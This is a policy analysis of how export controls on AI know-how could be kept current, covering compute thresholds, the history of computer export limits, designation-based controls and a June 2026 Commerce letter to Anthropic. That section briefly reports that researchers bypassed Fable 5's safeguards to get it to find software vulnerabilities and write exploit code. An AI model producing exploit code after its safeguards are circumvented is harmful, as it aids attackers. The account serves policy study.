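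### Leading models pass the threshold

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade.

When the United States adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in entry 4E091, it was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles in about five months, so the entry would soon have started to cover new models. After three years, the largest runs would use 125 times as much compute, and the entry would cover models trained with about a sixtieth of the compute used in those runs. Officials would have to keep raising the threshold to limit the entry to the most advanced models.

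### The same ability needs less compute

Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train can later be trained with fewer. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly this happened between 2012 and 2023. They compared 231 language models on standard collections of text, using a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They assumed that better methods made each parameter and piece of data more effective every year, and found the rates of improvement that best fitted the results.

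Since training compute is roughly six times parameters times data, the two improvements combine:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Better methods double the effective number of parameters in time T_N, effective data in time T_D, and effective compute in time T_C. If methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, they would double effective compute every 8 months.

The measured result was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In other words, the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.7-fold a year, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3. With a round figure of threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

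10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations in three years. A developer could then match the original model with less than 4 percent of the threshold.

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so their estimate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes those stages using METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Its estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, but one key quantity behind it comes from only two families of models. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a range from threefold to 60-fold.

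| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.5-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. It found that the rate for pre-training agrees with a separate estimate based on the cost of running finished models, adjusted for better hardware. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for drafters, but it is likely to be wrong by a good deal.

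These rates are about operations, whereas Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Costs can also fall because chips get cheaper, so officials can't use that estimate to decide how far to move a threshold expressed in operations.

A steady yearly rate may be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture, so a ten-year average could be too high for most years and far too low for the year in which a new architecture arrives.

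*The Closing Window*, which is about limits on training, concludes that governments would have to lower their thresholds as methods improve. Eventually developers could train dangerous models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, limits based on compute would probably stop working. How soon a foreign developer could train such models on so few chips depends partly on which methods reach it, and export controls on know-how are meant to influence that.

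Officials therefore face pressure to move the threshold in both directions. Protecting the lead of the most advanced developers would mean raising it 125-fold in three years, in line with the growth of their training runs. Stopping a particular ability from spreading, such as breaking into computer networks, would mean lowering it 27-fold over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 3,400, so the drafter has to choose the purpose before anyone can update the number. A threshold based on test scores doesn't need adjusting for efficiency, but the tests become less useful over time.

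### The know-how stops being secret

Information generally leaves export control automatically once it is published. But know-how that spreads through an industry without being published stays controlled until regulators remove it from the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) describes an outdated control, paragraph 2E003.b.2, which covered technical data on four manufacturing processes. Its parameters had not changed since the Wassenaar list began in 1996. By the time the Bureau removed the paragraph in February 2023, all four processes were in common commercial use, for example in making golf clubs and cars.

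A secret training method could remain controlled even after most of the industry knows it. This would happen if, for example, ten companies learned it by hiring one another's researchers and none of them published it. An entry for know-how would need a way to remove controls on methods that are widely known but unpublished.

### The performance limits for computers

The US limits on computer exports are the longest record of officials trying to keep a numerical threshold up to date. The original unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits up to the switch to Adjusted Peak Performance, and later rules document the changes after that. The figures below for 1996 to 2002 are for countries such as China and Russia.

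| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for everyone else |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS, under the new formula |
| September 2017 | 16 Weighted TeraFLOPS, up from 12.5 |
| March 2023 | 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS, up from 29 |

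Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, roughly doubling every year. Ordinary products drove the increases. The 2002 limit reportedly matched the score of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. In 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many would have needed a licence for sale to any buyer in China. Two decades after the 2002 limit was set, servers with 32 processor sockets were again approaching the limit, and the Wassenaar members raised the limit to 70.

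The older machines were still useful to weapons designers. By one widely repeated account, engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. Officials stopped controlling such machines because buyers could get them anywhere. GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, criticised the administration for basing its decisions on availability instead of assessing the risk to national security. It also found that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

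The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also went out of date. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that it had become a poor basis for export controls, and three more reports in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping it, but the United States did not replace it until 2006. According to the rule in the Federal Register, MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips had started to do for multimedia. This could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The new formula left that arithmetic out, although the later entry for AI chips counts it again.

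The same rule shows how quickly a limit on know-how can go out of date. In December 2005, Wassenaar members set the limit for computer software and technology at 0.04 Weighted TeraFLOPS, based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would be making by the end of 2007. In the 2022 list, the limit for development and production technology was 24 Weighted TeraFLOPS, 600 times as high.

Officials sometimes forgot to update related provisions. A rule on how agencies process licence applications contained a level of 500 MTOPS, and officials admitted in the 2006 notice that they had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit several times. They could make the same mistake with an AI threshold that appeared in an entry, its exceptions and its notes.

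These limits are an encouraging precedent in that a number is much easier to change than a description. But officials only ever had to decide how far to raise them, whereas with AI they would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower a limit.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The US Defense Department has also tried to maintain a list of important know-how across many fields. The idea came from a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), argued that export controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how and cover products only where these had direct military significance.

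The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. It found that selling a product rarely teaches the buyer how to make it, and that taking the product apart seldom helps much. It ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. Building a complete factory for the buyer and licensing a process with extensive teaching came near the top, and trade exhibits came last. The task force thought that buyers' promises about how they would use know-how gave no protection, because nobody can take know-how back after releasing it.

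Bucy's group also called a technological lead "extremely perishable". It argued that small improvements spread whatever governments do, so controls can only delay them. A major breakthrough is easier to protect, because few people understand it at first and its owners know that it is valuable. This distinction fits the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues later found in AI, and suggests that a short list of breakthroughs would stay useful for longer than a catalogue of small improvements.

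The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Defense Department to list critical technologies, starting with "arrays of design and manufacturing know-how", a phrase from Bucy's report. The department first published the list in 1980. It eventually had 20 sections and more than 500 datasheets, which described each technology and the level of performance at which it became critical. The list was meant to guide the Commerce Control List and did not itself bind exporters.

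GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that 9 of the list's 20 sections had gone ten years without an update, although the department aimed to revise every section at least every four years. The experts who wrote the updates were volunteers, and some had no time to take part. Officials from other parts of the department were supposed to check the work, but more than a third of them told GAO they lacked the technical knowledge to do so. A quarter did not review the lists at all, and the department counted their silence as agreement. Export control officials said they did not use the list because it was too broad and too old. In 1996, the Air Force had told its staff to stop using it.

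The department then tried to repair the list. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that the department doubled the yearly budget to $4 million, updated every section at least once and set a new goal of revising each one every two years. In 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and the updates stopped. Export control officials relied instead on their own networks of experts, whom they considered more reliable.

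The DoD Inspector General (2016) called the list ineffective and found that it had not changed since 2011. The department had asked unsuccessfully to be relieved of its legal duty to produce the list. It was using the Commerce Control List as a technical reference instead, although its own list was originally meant to inform the Commerce Control List. The department later began compiling a new list of critical programmes and technologies, but GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* found that the department had not decided how to communicate the new list to other agencies.

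A lack of money partly explains the failure, since the sections were updated while the budget was higher. But even then export control officials did not rely on the list, which suggests that its breadth was also a problem. Some other users found it helpful, including the staff who protect weapons against tampering. An outdated guide is mostly a nuisance to officials because they can ignore it, whereas exporters can't ignore an outdated entry in a binding control list.

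### Ways of keeping definitions current

Governments have several ways to keep an entry up to date. They differ most in what happens when the responsible people do nothing.

| Method | Who must act | How long it takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Wassenaar members, then each government | Up to a year until the next meeting, then often 9 to 15 months | The old wording stays in force |
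| Automatic indexing | Nobody, once the formula is in the rule | No time | Errors in the formula grow |
| Comparison with public models | Officials who assess those models | As long as the assessment takes | The threshold stays at its last value |
| Temporary entry | Officials who renew or replace it | A decision at least once a year | The control ends |
| Delegated powers | The agency | From the same day to more than a year | The old wording stays in force |

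#### Scheduled review

Wassenaar members have revised their lists every year since 1996. They make the decisions at a meeting in December, and each government then has to change its own rules. The computer limit that WorldECR (2017) reported, 16 Weighted TeraFLOPS, took nine months to come into force in the United States, and the increase to 70 took fifteen. US law requires a report to Congress 60 days before the computer limit changes. For the increase to 70, the government did not send that report until January 2023, more than a year after the members had agreed. For an earlier increase, from December 2009, it did not send the report until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

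If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about fourfold in fifteen months. The members expected the increase from 29 to 70 to allow for a few years of growth. The same proportional increase in an AI training threshold would last less than seven months if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, so it would be out of date before it took effect. Annual review is better suited to correcting definitions and removing obsolete paragraphs than to adjusting a compute threshold.

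#### Automatic indexing

An entry could contain a formula that changes the threshold on a set date each year. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a clause on this kind of indexing, but officials kept changing the computer limits one decision at a time.

For a threshold that tracks a fixed ability, the rule might be

threshold after t years = 10²⁶ / 3^t

A company could calculate the threshold for any future date and plan its projects around it. Indexing would also bring back under control some models that a new method had taken below the limit. After about eleven weeks, this formula would cover a model that needs only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the method itself could have gone abroad by then.

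The drafter may pick the wrong rate. If the formula assumes that the compute needed falls threefold a year but it actually falls sixfold, the threshold after three years will be eight times too high and will miss many of the models it was meant to cover. If the compute needed falls only twofold a year, the threshold will be more than three times too low. These errors compound each year, and a sudden change of architecture could make a previously accurate formula wrong within months. An index therefore still needs occasional checks, even though it updates the threshold automatically.

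#### Comparison with public models

The adjustment for published models in entry 4E091 did not require forecasting a rate, but it depended on regular official assessments. If officials stopped making them, companies would need licences for secret models weaker than ones that anyone could download. That would burden exporters but do little harm to security.

A threshold of this type also depends on which models developers choose to publish. A foreign developer could loosen US controls by publishing the weights of a better model than any already public, and the threshold would stay where it was if the leading developers stopped publishing weights.

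An entry for know-how that used the best published method as its baseline would adjust automatically when a controlled method became public. But exporters would have to follow the research closely, since a new paper could change which of their documents needed a licence. Know-how that is widespread but unpublished would also stay controlled, as the data on golf-club manufacturing did.

#### Temporary entries

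The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the US 0Y521 series for items that officials want to control before they have worked out a permanent entry. The Y stands for the product group's letter, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521.

A temporary entry lasts one year. The government can extend it twice, by a year each time, if it has proposed an international control to the relevant group of countries. After that, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security must decide that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* notes that companies cannot challenge a 0Y521 classification through the normal appeals process, which makes the time limit more important to them.

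Expiry dates prevent the neglect that kept paragraph 2E003.b.2 on the list for 27 years. They suit AI methods in one way, because many will be public or obsolete within a year or two. The 2020 entry for satellite-image software apparently lapsed after its extensions ran out, so officials did not have to repeal it.

The drawback is more serious for know-how than for goods. If an entry for a machine lapses by mistake, exporters may ship a few machines before officials restore it, but during a week's lapse in an entry for a training method, one message can give away the whole method, and restoring the entry won't make the method secret again. Officials could reduce this risk by scheduling the decision on renewal several months before the entry expires.

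#### Delegated powers

A legislature can set the purpose of a control and let an agency choose the details, which can make updates very fast. GAO reported that in August 2000 the President announced a limit of 28,000 MTOPS for countries such as Russia and China, effective immediately. Officials can also use licence exceptions to relax a control before the list is updated. The limit for those countries rose to 190,000 MTOPS in March 2002, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the general control level stayed at 28,000 until December 2003.

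Putting the details in a statute makes them harder to change. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard existed, but kept them because the law required it. He recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the requirement. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

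An agency that has the power to update an entry may still not do so. By 2023 the President had delegated the report on computer limits to the Commerce Secretary, and the change still took fifteen months. The Defense Department had full authority over its own list and let it go out of date. To keep entries on AI methods current, an agency would need permanent technical staff who follow unpublished research as well as papers, and companies would have to tell those staff about methods that no outsider knows.

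A workable arrangement would let the agency issue narrow, temporary entries for major breakthroughs and renew them only while the methods remain secret. If the staff or budget disappeared, old entries would expire on their own, but this would also end controls on any method that still mattered. Routine refinements would stay off the list, because most would spread or lose their value before officials had finished describing them.

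## Controls that designate companies, recipients or transactions

Even a temporary list entry for a single breakthrough needs someone who can describe it. A government can avoid the need for a description by controlling who takes part in an exchange. It can tell one company that it needs a licence to send something abroad, bar exports to a particular foreign developer, or stop its own citizens from helping that developer. Describing reinforcement learning as data filtering does little to help an engineer avoid a control that depends on who sends or receives the training method.

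The United States already designates recipients through the Entity List, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. For most of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including items not on the control list (EAR99). The Bureau added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, in January 2025. An American company therefore needs a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished training method, although no entry on the control list mentions training methods. It can usually send the same method to an unlisted Chinese developer without a licence, unless a catch-all control applies.

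### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models it had released three days earlier. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the description of what now needed a licence: "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Because Lutnick used the product names, nobody had to count training operations or run a test to identify the models.

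This was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified items or transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

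The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick had identified the item precisely but defined the recipients so broadly that American customers lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

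#### The case for acting quickly

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in an account that Rozenshtein quotes. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right about that, an ordinary rule would have been far too slow. The United States took eight years to adopt its intrusion software controls, and even a month of public notice would have revealed to attackers that a bypass existed.

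Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account. If other models could do the same work, the shutdown denied attackers very little.

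The argument for acting quickly is stronger for know-how than it was for Fable 5, because a government can cut off access to a model later but can't take back a training method once others have learned it.

#### The legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence for any item subject to the export regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Because this second power also covers unlisted items, Lutnick did not need a control list entry for AI models.

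The second ground fits the letter's scope badly. A risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence could justify restrictions on users in China and on likely intermediaries, but it much less clearly justifies requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

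Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence he had, whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

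#### The missing item

Mayer Brown's most technical objection is that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the models were "required" technology. Nobody can apply the "required" test without identifying such an item.

Rozenshtein suggests, as a partial answer, that some of a model's outputs could be technology for developing or using hacking tools. But the letter covered both models in full, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with hacking.

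The government could reply that a model is software, which, unlike technology, needs no other item to refer to. That would explain the missing item, but the deemed export rule does not cover machine-readable object code. If a finished model is more like object code than source code, letting a foreign employee in California use it is not a deemed export, which makes the restriction on foreign staff harder to justify.

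Either way, officials would have to show that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A remote user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

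The government's best counterargument is probably that remote access makes distillation possible. According to a Harvard Law Review piece, this is unconvincing because the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like source code.

#### Exemption, withdrawal and the lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Under the letter, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Controls that designate products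 by name can easily produce such results, because the names need not match the risks.

The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what it had to change, whereas a published entry would have set out the requirements in advance.

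Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, had sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian developers could no longer work with the models. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court therefore ruled on whether the government can use these powers to restrict access to a model.

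#### A letter about training methods

The legal objections would be weaker if a letter covered know-how instead of access. Sending an unpublished training recipe to an engineer abroad is plainly an export of information, and the model is the item that the recipe helps to develop. The Bureau could, for example, require a licence for "all unpublished information used to train Claude Mythos 5".

That wording would be far too vague in a public list. It works better in a letter, because the one company bound by it knows its own methods and can ask an official about doubtful cases. These letters are also confidential, so the government could describe a secret method in detail without revealing it to every rival. But officials could not rely on that confidentiality, because Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic within four days.

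The company would still have trouble deciding what the phrase covered. Most of the techniques used to make a new model were also used in older ones, so staff would have to ask whether a data filter from two years ago had become controlled. Officials also can't write a letter about a method they have never heard of. In June they acted because Amazon's researchers had found a problem in a product on sale, but outsiders get no such warning about a new training method before someone sends it abroad.

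### Chips in data centres abroad

The Bureau's rule of November 2026 deals with remote access more conventionally, by controlling the export of hardware rather than treating the use of a distant computer as an export. It requires a licence to export listed AI chips, or computers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers.

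The rule covers any customer headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, and any customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. So a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Unlike a list of names, the rule also covers start-ups that don't exist yet. Moonshot, for instance, was founded in 2023, so officials drawing up a list in 2022 could not have included it.

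Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure in the AI chip entry. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is 750 of these chips. Data centres count together if they are linked, meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 of these chips each would exceed the limit, although neither would by itself.

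These definitions are easier to apply than a description of a training method, but they do little to stop a customer from developing its own methods. If each of the 750 chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, while a small experiment of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations would take less than seven minutes. A Chinese company just below the limit could not train a leading model on those chips, but it could test about 200 research ideas a day.

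The licence requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case and does not automatically refuse those above the limit.

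An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. This raises some of the same problems as defining AI by its application. A shopping site's chatbot might answer questions and suggest products using a language model that could also write software. The site could also use the same chips for recommendations during the day and training at night. The data centre's owner would have to know what its customer was running, which many customers would rather not disclose.

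The rule depends little on technical vocabulary. Following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule. This makes almost no difference to what the rule covers, because coverage depends on the chips' scores and where the customer is headquartered. The same change could have altered the coverage of an entry that named techniques.

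The Bureau lists "algorithmic theft" among the activities that advanced models could support, but the rule does not restrict training methods, because the only technology it covers relates to the listed hardware. An American engineer would not need a licence under this rule to send a Chinese customer advice on using the 700 chips it was renting.

### Services for listed developers

Dagher, an AI policy researcher at Yale, wants to restrict part of that help. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reporting that the six leading Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American companies that supply training data.

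The Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rules exclude data that does not relate to an individual. Dagher proposes extending the rules to "covered AI development services". The government would publish lists of the types of data covered, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments, and of Chinese AI developers. American suppliers could not sell any listed type to any listed developer. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owned the customer and what the data would train. A supplier that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

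Dagher proposes a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, rather than an export control list. The Act does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials", so the proposal covers data supplied as a service and built to a customer's specification, and leaves out anything available to the general public. A software company could still publish a training environment online for everyone, including the listed developers.

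The restriction to services could leave a gap. If a supplier built an environment for an American developer and later offered an identical copy to a Chinese one, its lawyer could argue that the supplier was selling existing information, not a service, because it had not designed the copy for the Chinese developer. The government could close the gap by covering resales, but that would bring the rule closer to restricting the informational materials that the law protects.

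Listing types of data also requires some description, and a supplier could try to sell "reasoning traces" as "teaching materials". Relabelling would help the supplier less than under an entry that applied to everyone, because an official investigating a large sale to a listed AI developer would have good reason to ask what the teaching materials were for, whereas the same label on a sale to a school would be unremarkable.

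Dagher argues that the restriction would be easier to enforce than controls on access to models, because the suppliers have a few large customers instead of millions of users. The suppliers also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a violation. Existing law offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects.

The proposal would protect much of the know-how built into training environments. It would not cover a researcher who explained a new optimiser to a friend at a listed company, since nobody would be selling data. It also would not stop a listed developer from hiring people who used to build those environments.

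### Obligations on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that governments should regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, instead of setting rules for each model that passes a threshold. A company might qualify for designation because of its total spending on AI research and development, for example. The proposal is for domestic safety regulation, so it does not address which foreigners may receive which technology.

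The reasoning for regulating developers rather than individual models is still relevant to know-how. A developer's risks come from everything it does, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models, so a threshold for one model captures them poorly. An export rule that designated the company would cover a method from the day a researcher thought of it, as well as the company's failed experiments.

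The rule would still need to describe the information it covers, or the company would need a licence to send even information unrelated to AI abroad. The description could be fairly loose, such as "unpublished information about training AI models", because only a few large companies with their own compliance staff would have to apply it. The rule would mainly burden their everyday contact with foreign colleagues, suppliers and universities.

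A spending threshold would also miss small organisations with valuable ideas. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would exclude university laboratories, ten-person start-ups and many suppliers of training environments. A researcher who left a large company for one of these start-ups would take a good deal of know-how outside the rule. The government could impose a continuing duty on former employees, but it would then have to specify which parts of what they know they may not discuss.

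### Help from individuals

US law can restrict people's work without classifying their know-how. The Export Administration Regulations restrict "support" by US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist certain activities, such as making nuclear weapons or working for the military intelligence services of particular countries. The person needs a licence even if no controlled item is transferred.

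In October 2022 the Bureau extended these controls to cover work for factories in China that make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China. It could still send Dutch engineers with the same skills where Dutch law and other US rules allowed.

The controls already apply to some AI training. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that Americans may need a licence for any support they know will help to train a model for a company headquartered in China, if they also know the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An engineer who worked from memory, without any documents, could still need one.

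Support controls are the best fit for the least documented know-how because they apply whenever an engineer works for a restricted employer on a restricted project. An official does not have to decide whether the engineer's sense of which experiment to run next is "technology", or what it is required for. A government that wanted to go further could name AI developers that Americans may not work for without a licence, whatever the model is for.

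Restricting US persons from working for listed AI developers would seriously limit their choice of employer, even if they know nothing secret. It would also miss much of the workforce. A Chinese citizen who spends five years at an American AI company on a temporary visa and then returns home is no longer a US person. The ordinary controls on technology still apply to what that researcher learned, but they require the government to describe the controlled information. The restriction also wouldn't cover an American who goes to work for an unlisted developer on a civilian model.

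### Notice, discretion and unlisted recipients

Designation makes a control easier to apply for the company that receives the letter, but does little to help other companies. A public control-list entry lets every developer check its own models and methods against it. After the June letter, a competitor knew only that the government had told Anthropic to stop. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. HSF Kramer describes reports that officials then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model. Other developers could not tell from these events whether officials cared most about the abilities of Anthropic's model, the bypass or the company's response to it.

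In Diver's terms, the letter was transparent to only one company in the industry. This is tolerable in an emergency, when officials may know of only one dangerous product. It is a poor basis for a lasting control on know-how, because other developers may discover the same method independently without knowing that the government considers it dangerous.

Officials also have more freedom when they name a company than when they apply a numerical threshold. Anthropic was already in court with the government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Officials may have acted purely because of the bypass, but without published criteria they could not easily show this, and Anthropic's supporters could not disprove it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser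 (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could follow an urgent letter with a temporary 0Y521 entry, once it has worked out the technical parameters that concern it. The entry would notify other developers and put a time limit on the control. But these parameters are hard to define for training methods, and a public entry could reveal the secret the letter was meant to protect. A confidential letter with an expiry date and a duty to report to Congress might be a better compromise.

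The most persistent gap concerns undesignated recipients. An American start-up could share an unpublished method with a small company in Dubai that appears on no list and has no Chinese owner. If an engineer there passes the method to a listed developer, the second transfer may break US law, but American officials are unlikely to hear about it. Chips can be diverted the same way, but they are easier to trace because they have serial numbers and take up space in a data centre. A headquarters test covers more recipients than a list of names, but it still depends on the company that first shares the information knowing where it will end up. Requiring a licence for every foreign recipient would close the gap, but the description of the know-how would then matter as much as it did before.

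## Testing the definitions on the same pieces of know-how

Real know-how is a fairer test of a definition than invented methods, because developers' papers show when they first described a method, how much it improved results and how quickly others copied it. With invented methods, it is easy to find a case where a definition fails. Three techniques are well documented: reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, the "mixture-of-experts" design of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and an optimiser called Muon. Two other cases are less well documented but closer to what companies try to keep secret: a training environment that a developer commissions from a supplier, and an engineer's spoken account of failed training runs.

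### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, but kept the details secret. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *LLMs4All* (2025), the resulting model reasoned about as well as o1. DeepSeek had a version working by December, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using an internal R1 model to help train V3.

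DeepSeek started with V3's base model, which had only been through pre-training, and skipped the usual step of training on human-written examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded answers that were correct, or code that passed set tests, and gave a further reward for following the required format. It then compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same question:

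Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

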